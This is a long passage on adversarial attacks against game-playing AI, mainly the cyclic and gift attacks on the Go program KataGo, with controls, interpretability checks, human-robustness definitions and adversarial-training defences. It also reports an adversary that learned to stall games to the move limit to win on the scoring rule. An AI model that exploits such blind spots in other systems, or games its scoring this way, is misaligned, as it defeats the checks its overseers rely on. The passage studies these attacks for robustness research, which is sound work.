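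Masking the runner's view of this adversary would be of little use, because the runner can still trip over a body it can't see. If the masked runner kept losing, we could conclude that the wins depended on contact, but not that a better blocker had won fairly. Tripping over someone who is lying still may be as specific a flaw as falling over at the sight of them. The motionless baseline is more informative. It also puts a body on the ground but almost never stops the original runner, so where the new adversary places itself must matter.

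The masked runner's 99% win rate is against an adversary trained against the sighted runner. An adversary trained against the masked runner might well find a way to trip it, so masking explains one attack but doesn't provide a general defence.

An adversary's win rate also depends on how the contest scores a fall. In the original version of the wrestling contests, a player who falls before the opponent has touched it only draws. Gleave and colleagues counted this as a loss, so that an adversary could win without contact. Bui, Mai and Nguyen later attacked victims in the same set of contests (*Imitating Opponent to Win*, 2022). They found that the victim in Sumo Ants could easily get a draw by jumping to the ground untouched, and many contests ended that way, so their adversaries had trouble winning. A low win rate under such a rule may mean only that a confused victim gets a draw when it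 collapses.

Gleave and colleagues' own adversaries also did badly in Sumo Ants, where a fall without contact did count as a loss. They proposed that the attack gets weaker when the adversary controls fewer of the numbers that the victim observes, 15 for an ant's joints compared with 24 for a humanoid's. This is plausible, but a four-legged body is also much harder to topple, so a confused ant may stay on its feet where a humanoid would fall.

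### Simple opponents in Go

The mask works because the simulator keeps the opponent's body separate from the victim's view of it. Gleave and colleagues list the simple link between the adversary's actions and the victim's observations as a limitation of their experiments. Researchers need other comparisons for Go because the opponent's stones are part of the position. A program that can't see them doesn't know which points are free, which of its groups are in danger or who is ahead, so it would lose to anyone.

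Wang and colleagues began with four opponents that follow a fixed rule and learn nothing:

- The edge attack plays random legal moves in the outermost square of points that still has room.
- The spiral attack plays in the same area but goes round it counterclockwise in order.
- The random attack chooses any legal move with equal probability.
- Mirror Go copies KataGo's last move, reflected across a diagonal of the board.

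All four pass after KataGo passes if ending the game at that point would win.

The edge attack was the most successful, winning 45% of its games when KataGo played Black without search. None of the four attacks worked well once KataGo had at least 4 visits, and none worked well against the version with the passing patch, even without search. Mirror Go occasionally beat the patched version, probably because a program can play good moves for a long time before one happens to break the symmetry.

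These results weaken the claims one could make for the pass attack. If random moves near the edge win almost half the games as White, an opponent with no strategy can exploit part of the flaw. But the simple opponents mostly won because White gets 6.5 points for moving second, and they almost never won as Black, while the trained adversary won with both colours, often by more than 50 points. Since the patch mainly restricts passing, its effect on the edge attack suggests that an early pass decided those games too.

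An older KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, did much worse. Without search, it lost every game to both the edge attack and the random attack. The trained pass-attack adversary, once it had specialised against the newest network, won only about 22% of its games against this older one, far fewer than an opponent that picks its moves at random. Without the baselines, someone who tested the adversary on the older network might have reported that the attack partly transfers.

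For the cyclic attack, the simple opponents are a weaker control. They show that the patched KataGo doesn't lose to just any peculiar play, since without search it lost every game to the cyclic adversary and almost none to the simple opponents. But Wang and colleagues modelled these opponents on a trained adversary that plays around the edge, and none of them tries to surround anything. A better control would be an opponent that plays low moves and starts a small group inside KataGo's area, but never completes the capture. If that opponent lost, the cyclic adversary's wins would have to depend on the capture.

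A control with an ordinary opponent is also necessary, as in the robot contests. A strong ordinary program nearly always beats KataGo without search, as KataGo's 2019 network did with 1,600 visits. The adversaries had 600 visits, so their near-perfect win rates against a victim without search are not surprising. But superior search can't explain the cyclic adversary's wins against a victim with 4,096 visits, because that victim searches almost seven times as much as the adversary, and its larger network takes about 48 times as much computation to evaluate one position.

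### Changing the victim and the board

The passing patch was a control for the pass attack, which stopped winning once KataGo could no longer pass early. For the cyclic adversary, the control was a test against the original, unpatched KataGo, which it beat in 97.3% of games. It also won all 1,000 games against the original playing without search, and the team checked that none of its wins came from an early pass. The test against the original was necessary because an adversary can win by exploiting the patch itself. Another of the team's adversaries, whose training started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up seki positions, where the patch forces KataGo to play a losing move. It consistently beat the patched program this way but lost to the original.

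Any flaw that the two versions share could therefore be the cause, but results on different board sizes narrow the possibilities. The adversaries trained on boards from 7×7 to 19×19, and Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic one on each size against KataGo with 8,192 visits. It builds its ring and wins only on boards of at least 12×12. The pass-attack adversary, which doesn't need a ring, beats KataGo without search on every size.

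A general weakness against strange play should appear on small boards too, so the pattern favours the ring as the cause. It isn't conclusive, because only 11% of the training games were on boards smaller than 12×12, so the adversary may lack practice on them as well as room to form the ring.

### What KataGo's win estimates reveal

Wang and colleagues scored every estimate against the final result to measure how unusual it is for KataGo to stay above 99% confidence until shortly before it loses the ring. If the network gave probability $p$ to the result that occurred, the error is $-\ln p$. An estimate of 50% has an error of 0.69 whoever wins, while a 99% estimate of winning has an error of 4.6 if the player loses.

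In the games the adversary won, KataGo's average error stayed high for most of the game and fell to about its level in self-play games only 40 to 50 moves before the end. The self-play games are the control, and they show that the error isn't just the normal uncertainty of a long game. The adversary's estimates for the same games changed much more slowly and were less confident.

When a program loses to a better player, its estimated chance of winning usually falls as the other side gains ground. KataGo's estimates are hard to reconcile with this pattern. They also rule out, at least until the end of the game, the possibility that KataGo evaluated its position as bad but had no good reply.

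The victim's confidence before it loses can't identify the cause by itself, because every player who walks into a trap is overconfident beforehand. KataGo was just as confident before its losing passes in the pass attack, for a different reason. To find the mistake, someone has to look at the games. Kellin Pelrine did this in his review of the cyclic adversary's training. In every win he examined against a patched victim, the adversary captured an important group that the victim had misjudged. He found no game in which the victim had merely played too cautiously and fallen behind.

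His review also shows that a victim can have a flaw but rarely lose because of it. As training went on, the adversary's win rate fell against the earliest and weakest KataGo network in its curriculum. Pelrine suspects this network judged the threatened groups no better than the others did. Like human beginners, it makes many needless defensive moves when far ahead, and some of them happen to save the group. An adversary's low win rate against a program is therefore poor evidence that the program understands the positions where stronger programs go wrong.

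### Breaking the ring with one stone

The closest equivalent to a mask in Go is a pair of positions that differ only in whether the ring is closed. Wang and colleagues made such pairs by changing the colour of one stone or two neighbouring stones, or by moving a stone one point over. They chose changes that affected almost nothing else. In pairs from real games, the score changed by at most one point, and the winner, the best next moves, the number of liberties and the groups that were alive or dead stayed the same.

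Many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently, even though both boards contain the same odd stones near the edge and the same history of poor moves by the opponent. The ring can explain this difference, but a general tendency to rate strange positions poorly can't. This result is more specific than any comparison of win rates, although it comes from a few positions that the researchers selected or built by hand and evaluated without search.

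David Wu has suggested that the network may rate a ring-shaped group as very safe because it counts the same liberties more than once. As the network processes the board, information about a group spreads from stone to stone. In a ring, this information can travel all the way round, and the network may not detect that it has returned to a stone it has already counted.

Wang and colleagues compared activations within each pair to find where in the network the error occurs. KataGo's network processes the board in about 40 successive layers. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. The closed and broken rings produced fairly similar activations in layer 25, but in layer 26 two or three channels differed strongly across the entire board.

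Two additional checks used other pairs of positions. In one pair, the ring was already broken in both positions, and the stone that changed had no effect on it. The same channels showed nothing unusual, so they don't respond to just any altered stone. In the other pair, the ring was actually safe, and KataGo judged it safe. The channels still stood out, but more faintly.

Wang and colleagues also compared nine networks from successive stages of KataGo's training, the last two of which had practised on ring positions. On the same position with a closed ring, those two differed much more from the 2022 network than the others did, so ordinary further training doesn't explain the change. In layer 26, practice on rings had altered the same channels that breaking the ring altered.

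The channels are closely connected with rings, but the error may begin earlier. The networks trained on rings already diverged noticeably from the rest around layer 21, so layer 26 might only reflect an error from earlier layers. Even a network that evaluated rings perfectly would need some activations that differ between a closed ring and a broken one. Wang and colleagues observed the channels without altering them, but suggest them as a possible target for changes. Someone could replace the channels' values for a closed ring with those for the broken one. If KataGo then correctly evaluated the group as dead, the channels would be part of the cause of the error.

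## Human judgement and repeatable strategies

The controls trace KataGo's losses to its handling of rings, but they don't show how serious a mistake it is to misjudge one. Losing to a trap too deep for any player to foresee would be weak evidence of a flaw, so Tseng and colleagues compare KataGo's moves with those a person would make in the same position.

### The definition of human robustness

Under one definition, a system is human-robust in a given environment if an omniscient observer can never find a point at which handing some decisions to a person would lead to a substantially better outcome. The person must have ordinary skill and no hindsight, and must improve the outcome consistently and intentionally. In Go, the environment is a set of opponents, and a program is not human-robust if it loses a game that such a person could have won by taking over for a few moves.

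The observer, who knows how the game ends, chooses the moment for the person, who doesn't. The person could not choose it fairly. If they hadn't seen the rest of the game, they would have to foresee the program's blunders or play better than the program throughout, and nobody can consistently outplay a superhuman program. Seeing the rest of the game would show them which move turned out badly.

This still gives the person a hint. An amateur asked to choose one move in a 300-move game will suspect that something is about to go wrong and look for it. A fair trial would also include ordinary positions with no such danger.

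The term "ordinary skill" comes from patent law, where it means normal knowledge of a field without genius. Testers can set the level at amateur, professional or world champion, and a higher level makes the standard harder for the program to pass.

The word "consistently" rules out luck, since a person might hit on a saving move by chance. Let $w_S(x)$ be the program's chance of winning from position $x$ if it plays on alone, and $w_H(x)$ its chance if a person makes the next few decisions. The program then fails if its games contain a position $x$ with

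$$w_H(x)\ge c\qquad\text{and}\qquad w_H(x)-w_S(x)\ge\delta,$$

where $c$ is how reliable the person must be and $\delta$ is how large an improvement counts as substantial. In Go, the natural improvement is a win instead of a loss. A stricter version would also count a gain of more than about five points, but Tseng and colleagues saw no need for it, because every program they tested already fails the weaker version.

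The word "intentionally" excludes good moves that people make for bad reasons. Some beginners rush to capture stones that the opponent can't save. This wastes moves, but it can also remove stones an adversary would have used later. Once these beginners learn that the captures are unnecessary, they stop making them and lose the protection.

### A ring and a gift

The network that KataGo's developer released in December 2023 had trained on ring positions for a year. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes a game that this network lost as White while searching 65,536 visits per move. The adversary built a group in the centre, which KataGo had loosely surrounded by move 98. KataGo later closed the ring, and the adversary began to surround it in turn. KataGo had its last chance to save the ring at move 210, but it played elsewhere instead of connecting its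 stones. The adversary then played at the connecting point and captured the ring at move 217.

The observer would hand White's position to a person at move 210 or a little earlier. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur can defend against their attacks almost every time. In several of the cyclic attacks, the person can capture the stones inside the ring first, because those stones have few liberties and cannot be defended.

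This claim rests on Kellin Pelrine's analysis of the positions, not on a trial with amateurs who had never heard of the attack. Pelrine knows the attack well, so he has some of the hindsight that the definition excludes. Lan and colleagues did have amateurs review their altered positions, but only after the program had made its mistake. Still, the defence here is so short that a proper trial would probably not overturn the claim.

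The same network also fell for an attack without a ring, called the gift attack. It works as follows:

1. KataGo has one stone in a small space beside a dead group of the adversary's. It adds a second stone there for no good reason, and the adversary can now capture both.
2. The adversary captures the two stones by playing a single stone.
3. KataGo would like to capture that stone in return. This would restore the board as it was before the gift, and the positional superko rule forbids any move that repeats an earlier board position.
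4. The adversary therefore gets an extra turn in this area, which it uses to make the dead group safe.

In one game, KataGo played White with 512 visits and by move 24 estimated its chance of winning at 98%. From move 206 it offered two stones several times without harm. At move 263 the adversary secured one of the two enclosed points that its group at the top needed to live, so another offer there would revive the group. KataGo made that offer at move 344, and the adversary captured the stones and had its second point by move 347. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

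A person would not offer the stones and could connect them instead. KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and its network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids. The gift would gain nothing even without the rule. The gift is a clearer failure of human robustness than the ring, because avoiding it takes no foresight about a long encirclement. The adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits, eight times the number at which Tseng and colleagues estimate this network becomes superhuman.

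### An opponent that resigns to people

No practical program could meet the standard against every conceivable opponent. Tseng and colleagues imagine an opponent that plays far better Go than the program under test but resigns at any sign of human intervention. The program loses every game, but a person who takes over wins at once. The program therefore doesn't meet the definition of human-robust, even though it may not have made any mistake that a person would have avoided.

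They therefore make the definition depend on a particular set of opponents. In their experiments, the set is those that someone can train with a reasonable amount of computation and gray-box access to the program.

That limit excludes an overwhelmingly strong opponent but still allows the trick of resigning. With gray-box access, an attacker can play the moves chosen by the program's own network, which wins about half the games without any training. The attacker could then resign whenever its opponent plays a move to which the network gives almost no probability. A person who took over a lost position would soon play such a move and win by resignation.

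A strict reading of "intentionally" excludes wins against both opponents, because the person plays an ordinary move and wins for a reason unrelated to the move. In the ring game, by contrast, connecting at move 210 saves the stones whoever is playing Black. It therefore seems better to require that the person's move improve the position against sound play, not just against the current opponent.

### Why should people be the standard?

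The practical argument is that a human-robust program fails only where people would also fail, so replacing a person with it creates no new weaknesses. It is also easy to show that a program is not human-robust, because one position where it clearly fails and a person would not is enough.

But human ability has no special place in game theory. An attack that beats the program in every game and takes little computation to train would not count if no person could have found the defence. Tseng and colleagues cover that case with a separate requirement that a successful adversary should take a lot of computation to train. The human standard can also change while the program stays the same. Now that many Go players have heard of the cyclic attack, watching out for rings may become part of ordinary skill.

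People are useful as a reference in Go mainly because they learn the game differently from the programs, and so are less likely to share their flaws. Most leading programs misjudge rings of stones, so comparing one program with another could easily miss the problem. People can be weaker than KataGo overall and still be a useful reference, as long as they are better in the positions where it goes wrong.

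### Regret against a reference program

In some games nobody plays well enough to provide a standard, or it is unclear what ordinary skill would mean. In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) uses other programs as the standard. His method, MADRID, searches for situations in which a reference policy does better than the program under test. He applied it to TiZero, a program that plays a football video game.

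The size of the shortfall is called regret. If $u(\rho,\ell)$ is the average result of policy $\rho$ from starting situation $\ell$, the regret of the tested policy $\pi$ is, in its simplest form,

$$R(\ell,\rho)=u(\rho,\ell)-u(\pi,\ell).$$

MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and keeps an archive of situations, sorted by cell and reference policy. In each round, it takes a stored situation, changes it slightly and computes the regret against the matching reference policy. The new situation enters the archive if its regret is higher than that of the situation already stored for that cell and policy. Because the cells are separate, the search can't fill the archive with variations on a single situation in front of goal.

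Samvelyan ran the search three times with different random seeds and collected a variety of situations that TiZero handles badly, including one that involves the offside rule. He also measured how often the reference policies score against TiZero. One of them is called TiZero-048, which suggests that it is a saved version of the same program. Such a reference needn't be stronger than TiZero overall, just as an amateur who saves a ring needn't be stronger than KataGo.

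Low regret is weak evidence of robustness, because the reference policies may share the agent's flaw. If Leela Zero, another leading Go program, served as the reference for KataGo, both might lose the same ring of stones, and the regret would then be zero. High regret reveals a mistake but doesn't show that an opponent could bring it about, because MADRID sets up its situations directly, as Lan and colleagues did with their extra stones. Regret also has no counterpart to "intentionally", so a reference policy that does well by accident counts as much as one that plays soundly.

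### Replaying one winning game

Suppose a Go program is deterministic, so it always makes the same move in the same position. If a stronger program beats it once by playing better Go, anyone can then beat it every time by repeating the winner's moves.

The person or script that replays the moves always beats the victim, uses almost no computation and makes only legal moves. It also loses to any novice, because the recorded moves stop making sense as soon as the replies differ. It therefore passes the tests of exploitability and non-transitivity, as well as any limit on computation, and the victim may be playing at full strength under its usual rules. But the replay exploits the victim's predictability rather than any particular misjudgement, and the victim's developer could stop it by making the program choose at random between moves of nearly equal value.

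Human judgement distinguishes this replay from the cyclic attack. If the stronger program won through superior skill, an ordinary person might not have been able to rescue the game at any point. But an ordinary person could rescue the victim in a replay of a game lost to the cyclic attack, so it also matters whether the attack still works when the victim varies its moves.

KataGo's search and its choice of moves both involve some randomness. If it repeated each recorded move 99% of the time, it would make 100 moves without deviating from the recording in only 37% of games. For a script to win 97.3% of games by replaying the recording, KataGo would have to repeat each move about 99.97% of the time.

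The published games don't look like replays either. *Positional adversarial training* lists a random sample of ten games by the gift adversary, which won nine of them. It won with both colours, by margins from 10.5 to 105.5 points and after 289 to 415 moves.

It is also implausible that the adversaries memorised a large library of games. If KataGo had two reasonable moves on only 50 of its turns, there would be about $10^{15}$ sequences to store. The adversaries' networks have about one million parameters, so they must respond to patterns that many games share.

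An adversary might still rely on a memorised local shape that happens to fool one network. The adversary that won the game with the last chance at move 210 comes close to this, building nearly the same arrangement inside the ring every time, with a distinctive pattern called a double cut. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's practice on rings left fewer ways to attack it and so pushed the adversary towards a narrow method. Testing an adversary against other programs shows how much it depends on such details.

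### Transfer to other programs

Wang and colleagues tested the original cyclic adversary, without retraining, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF had 80,000. At these settings, each usually beats KataGo playing with 128 visits. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%, 95% confidence interval about 3% to 12%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%, about 1% to 8%).

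Even these low win rates are far above what a novice would achieve, and the adversary reached them while its search was still predicting KataGo's replies. The wins are therefore good evidence that part of the attack works on other programs, but the losses suggest that the adversary's timing and choice of moves depend heavily on KataGo.

The cyclic adversary's success varies across KataGo's networks. Once fully trained, it did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training and badly against an earlier one. Early in its own training, it could beat that earlier network but not the later ones. Wang and colleagues take such results to mean that each network has its own vulnerabilities. This fits the idea of a memorised set-up, though needless defensive moves may also have saved the earlier network in some games.

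Later adversaries provide stronger evidence for a common strategy. Tseng and colleagues trained one against a KataGo network that they had trained against successive attacks over nine rounds. It won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. Another adversary, which makes unusually large rings, trained against KataGo's May 2024 network. At 65,536 visits, it won 35% of its games against the December network, while the adversary trained against the December network won 27%. The May and December networks are closely related because they come from the same training run. Still, an attack that relied on the peculiarities of the May network should not beat the December network more often than an attack trained against the December network does.

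The original adversary also won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits against a program that Tseng and colleagues trained from scratch. That program used a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, and learned only from its own games.

The gift adversary didn't transfer in these tests, winning no games against KataGo's 2022 network or the vision transformer even when they used only four visits. But David Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge positions from the gift attack. The adversary was probably too specialised to lead those networks into such positions. Failed transfer is therefore poor evidence that a flaw is unique to one network, although successful transfer is good evidence that the flaw is shared.

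### What an expert could repeat

Pelrine learned the cyclic attack by studying the original adversary's games, and he played without help from a program. He won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, then the strongest bot available there. According to *Human games*, he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Fifteen games is a small sample, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for his win rate is still about 68%.

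He also beat the bot after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones. A professional with a nine-stone handicap would almost never lose to any human or program. The world's top-ranked player received two stones in his 2026 match against KataGo.

Pelrine won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and he also beat both Leela Zero and KataGo at 100,000 visits. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, although Leela Zero played at a higher setting than in Pelrine's nine games. The difference suggests that Leela Zero has the flaw but the adversary was bad at exploiting it in an unfamiliar opponent. Wang and colleagues report that other people have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

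Pelrine's wins are strong evidence against the memorised-game explanation, because he could not run his opponents' networks to predict their replies and the positions differed from game to game. The wins establish that the adversary's games contain a strategy that works without the adversary. The adversary's network may still not represent that strategy in any general form, since a strong player can extract a general idea from a narrow program's games.

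Pelrine later tried to repeat the newer attacks, with less consistent results:

| Attack | Victim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic attack on the vision transformer | Vision transformer, 65,536 visits | Won, and found it the easiest of these attacks |
| Large ring | KataGo of December 2023, 4,096 visits | Won on the third attempt |
| Ring with a double cut | KataGo of December 2023, 512 visits | Won after more than 20 attempts |
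| Gift attack | KataGo of December 2023, 1 visit | Won after some failures |
| Gift attack | KataGo of December 2023, 256 and 512 visits | Several attempts, no wins |

In his failed gift attacks at 256 and 512 visits, Pelrine built the right positions, but KataGo never offered the stones. Tseng and colleagues think the attack works only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't search that area thoroughly enough to find what follows. If there are more valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo will play those, and if there are none, it will search the gift more thoroughly. The adversary can probably strike this balance because it runs KataGo's network during its own search.

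An attack can therefore meet one part of the human criterion and fail the other. At 512 visits, the gift attack makes KataGo commit an error that any competent player would avoid, but the one expert who tried to reproduce the attack could not. It would be odd to conclude that KataGo was not under attack in the 91% of games it lost. Human replication is better treated as evidence of a general strategy than as a requirement for an attack.

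A successful replication may still differ from the original. In his win with the double cut, Pelrine added a second threat. His move at 277 threatened to cut off some valuable stones attached to the ring and also took away one of the ring's liberties. KataGo gave up those stones. It could still have saved the ring at move 280, but it played elsewhere. Tseng and colleagues found that the adversary doesn't seem to use such double threats. It may exploit subtler blind spots found by running KataGo's network, or its strategy may have another component that Pelrine didn't identify.

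## How robustness should be established

Pelrine's failed attempts at the gift attack were evidence about his ability as an attacker, but someone who had seen only those attempts might have concluded that KataGo was safe from the attack at 512 visits.

### What a failed attack shows

A robustness claim covers every opponent in some set $\Sigma$, such as all those that someone could train with gray-box access and a given amount of computation. For a fixed agent $\pi$ and a tolerable loss $\varepsilon$, it says that

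$$u(\sigma,\pi)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in\Sigma.$$

A single opponent in $\Sigma$ that wins more than $\varepsilon$ refutes the claim, but one that wins less doesn't prove it. Another opponent in $\Sigma$ might win more, and the same attacker might have succeeded with more training, a different starting point or better luck. A failed attack therefore gives only a low lower bound on exploitability.

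A failed search for a winning opponent proves that none exists only if the search was exhaustive, as it can be in toy poker games where a computer can find the exact best response. Very small Go boards come close to allowing such a search. David Wu regards 8×8 Go as tentatively solved, though not rigorously, and Tseng and colleagues found that none of their adversaries could carry out a ring or gift attack on boards smaller than 11×11. The adversaries won some games on 7×7 and 8×8 boards, but by ordinary play as Black. When KataGo plays itself at those sizes, Black also wins every game, probably because White's compensation is too small. Nobody can search exhaustively on a full-size board, so evidence of robustness there has to come from failed attacks.

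### Fixed and adaptive attacks

How much evidence of robustness a failed attack provides depends first on whether the attack was fixed, meaning it was developed before the defence, or adaptive, meaning the attacker trained against the defended agent. An agent can learn to stop a fixed attack by recognising its details, without correcting the error that the attack exploits.

Researchers working on image classifiers had this problem first. Many of their defences stopped the attacks known at the time but then failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) therefore advises anyone who proposes a defence to try to break it with adaptive attacks.

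KataGo went through the same sequence. By May 2023, it had been trained on ring positions for five months. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, that month's network beat the original cyclic adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games, even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this network, and the retrained adversary won 47% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The first test had a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, but playing more games would only have measured more precisely how KataGo performed against an attack that no real attacker would still be using.

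### Three defences and the attacks that broke them

Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo's practice on ring positions and two defences of their own. All of them did well against the adversaries that already existed and badly against new ones:

| Defended network | Win rate of an earlier adversary | Win rate of an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
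| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | about 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The first defence is positional adversarial training, in which some self-play games start from positions that already contain a ring. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using handwritten positions of this kind to start 0.08% of games. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other kinds of ring.

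After a year of this, the original adversary no longer won any games. Tseng and colleagues took the version that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it against newer KataGo networks as they came out. It came to win 92% of its games against the December 2023 network, using only a slight variant of the original strategy. KataGo did better with more search, but the adversary still won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

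In February 2024, the developer added positions from the ring and gift adversaries. The defence worked again. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds larger, oblong rings and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits. It was still improving when they stopped the run, because games against a victim with that much search took a lot of compute.

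For the second defence, iterated adversarial training, they repeated this exchange deliberately. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim against the latest adversary until the victim's results stopped improving. After every round except the last, they trained the adversary against the new victim. The victim played whole games against the adversary instead of starting from selected positions. These made up 18% of its games, and the rest were self-play to preserve its general strength. In earlier trials, too little self-play had often weakened the network, while too much had slowed its progress against the adversary.

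The final network, v9, is the defended version that loses to the original KataGo but beats the cyclic adversary. It also beat all eight adversaries that the rounds had produced. With 256 visits, the victims soon won over 95% of games against the adversary they were training on, but they rarely reached 100%, even though those adversaries play very weak Go apart from the one trick.

Tseng and colleagues then trained a ninth adversary against v9, and it won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. All nine adversaries used rings, but the details changed from round to round. Some built a large group inside the ring, others built a tiny one, and two used ko fights. A person who can handle one version can handle them all, so v9 had apparently learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general.

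### Why attackers need separate starting points

Each adversary in these rounds began as a copy of the one before, so v9 had trained against a single family of attacks. A real attacker might never have seen those attacks, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against v9 without using any of the networks from rounds one to eight.

The first started from an early adversary that could beat KataGo only when KataGo played without search, and that did not yet build rings. It still learned a ring attack, and it won 81% of games when v9 had 512 visits. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, the adversary begins its games by getting v9 to form bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. The joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one point in the gap, the owner can connect by playing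 on the other.

These joints become part of a large ring. The adversary surrounds the ring and finally threatens to split one of the joints, and v9 makes the usual connecting move. This fills a liberty that the ring needs, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. v9 could have saved the ring by taking some of the adversary's stones, many of which were open to immediate capture.

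The second adversary started from the original cyclic adversary and won 91% of games at 512 visits. It passes on its first few moves. When it plays Black, v9 could pass in reply and win at once on White's compensation points, but a KataGo setting prevents this. With the setting off, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black. Tseng and colleagues think training with the setting off would have produced a different ring attack, though they did not try it.

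Both adversaries searched slightly more than v9 in these games (600 visits to its 512), but that doesn't explain their wins. With only 64 visits, the first adversary still won more than half its games, and the second won as often as it did with 600.

When v9 used 4,096 visits, however, the two separate adversaries won only 4% and 5% of games, while the ninth adversary from the original family won 59%. Attackers from separate starting points therefore fail under different conditions, but they aren't stronger in general. A tester who had used only the two separate adversaries would think that 4,096 visits made v9 nearly safe, and one who had used only the first eight from the original family would think it safe at a few hundred.

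### When an attack stalls

Three earlier networks, v5, v6 and v8, looked more robust than v9 because the adversaries trained against them had low win rates once the victims had 16 visits or more. If the project had ended after the eighth round, v8 might have looked like a success.

However, the ninth adversary beats every network in the series, even at 4,096 visits. The three networks were vulnerable all along, and the attacks on them had stalled. Tseng and colleagues suspect that these adversaries got stuck refining the first weak attack they found. Two of them had fairly short training runs, but the adversary for v5 trained for about 860 GPU-days, not far below the ninth adversary's 1,005. These networks could still be harder to attack than v9, in that an attacker needs longer to find something that works.

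Other runs came close to ending as false evidence of robustness:

- In the fourth round, the adversary won only 3% of games against a victim with 64 visits and showed no sign of improving. It made progress after the team started it again against the same victim with 4 visits.
- The team had planned to stop the seventh adversary after 200 million training steps. Its win rate began to rise noticeably faster at 190 million, so they let it continue.
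- An adversary that started as a copy of the 2022 KataGo network made no progress against that network in 50 million steps, although the original cyclic adversary had learned to beat it from a random start.

Three of the nine runs stalled. If roughly a third of attacks stall even against a vulnerable victim, one failed run is weak evidence of robustness. Three independent runs against such a victim would all fail only about 4% of the time ($1/27$), so three failures are much stronger evidence. But runs that start from the same adversary and follow the same curriculum may all stall for the same reason, so three failures among them are weaker evidence than three independent failures.

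A failed attack is also stronger evidence of robustness if the same method, with the same budget, succeeds against a victim known to be vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues compared their first separate adversary, which attacked v9, with the original adversary, which had attacked undefended KataGo. At 256 visits, the new adversary reached a 60% win rate sooner than the original had. At 4,096 visits, the original had improved rapidly, while the new one levelled off at 4%. This is good evidence that the defence made high-search attacks harder to find, even though the ninth adversary proves that they exist.

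Errors can also make an attack look more successful than it is. Early in its training, the gift adversary learned to prolong games with ko fights until they reached the move limit, and at one point 59% of its training games ended that way. The training program then scored the unfinished board, so the adversary could win by stalling in a position it would have lost had play continued. The adversary stopped stalling after the team began to count such games as losses, and later as worse than any ordinary loss.

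### Is the network or self-play to blame?

A developer who knew what caused the ring flaw could target that cause instead of defending against one attack after another. Researchers first suspected the type of network. The Go programs known to misjudge rings all use, or probably use, convolutional networks. In such a network, each layer computes a point's new values from the point itself and its close neighbours, so information about a long group has to travel along it in steps. Wu's suggestion that the network counts the same liberties twice as information goes round a ring fits this design well.

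Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer divides the board into patches of two by two points, and in every layer each patch can use information from any other. If the flaw depended on passing information from neighbour to neighbour, this network should not have it.

Because the transformer learned only from its own games, it could not have copied mistakes from a convolutional program. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it plays at about the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. They then trained the original cyclic adversary further against it, and the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

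The adversary also beats the network on 13×13 boards, which suggests that the network doesn't lose because its 16 layers are too few to analyse a full-size board. If that were the problem, it should do better on smaller boards. Tseng and colleagues built an 11×11 position by hand in which Black is winning and White has a ring. With 512 visits, the transformer puts White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they swap one stone to break the ring, the estimate falls to 1.7%, which is about right.

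So the flaw does not require a convolutional network. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about the three defences, had suspected convolutions but wrote that the guess looked wrong. Convolutions may still contribute to KataGo's flaw. A small convolutional network the team trained the same way became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, so the transformer may be slightly more resistant. Tseng and colleagues also cite a parallel study in which a hybrid of the two designs handled ring positions better than a convolutional network but still made mistakes.

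The experiment doesn't prove that self-play is the cause either, because the transformer shared KataGo's inputs, output layers and most of its training method. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the common weakness lies in this type of training or in neural networks more generally.

Wu's explanation in the *Beyond the Board* discussion is that self-play produces too few rings. Ring fights have an enormous number of combinations because they differ in the size of the ring, the number of liberties on each side, the state of the group inside and much else. Ordinary fights also have an enormous number of combinations, but they come up often enough for the network to learn them. What it learns from them doesn't carry over well enough to rings. He expects any one adversary to find one or two of the many remaining flaws, more or less by chance, and exploit those without looking for the rest.

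This would explain why new ring attacks keep succeeding. But v9 played nearly a fifth of its training games against ring adversaries and still lost to variations that people find no harder. Rarity alone can't explain those losses, so Wu's account must also assume that the network generalises poorly from one ring to another. It doesn't explain why people generalise so much better from far fewer examples.

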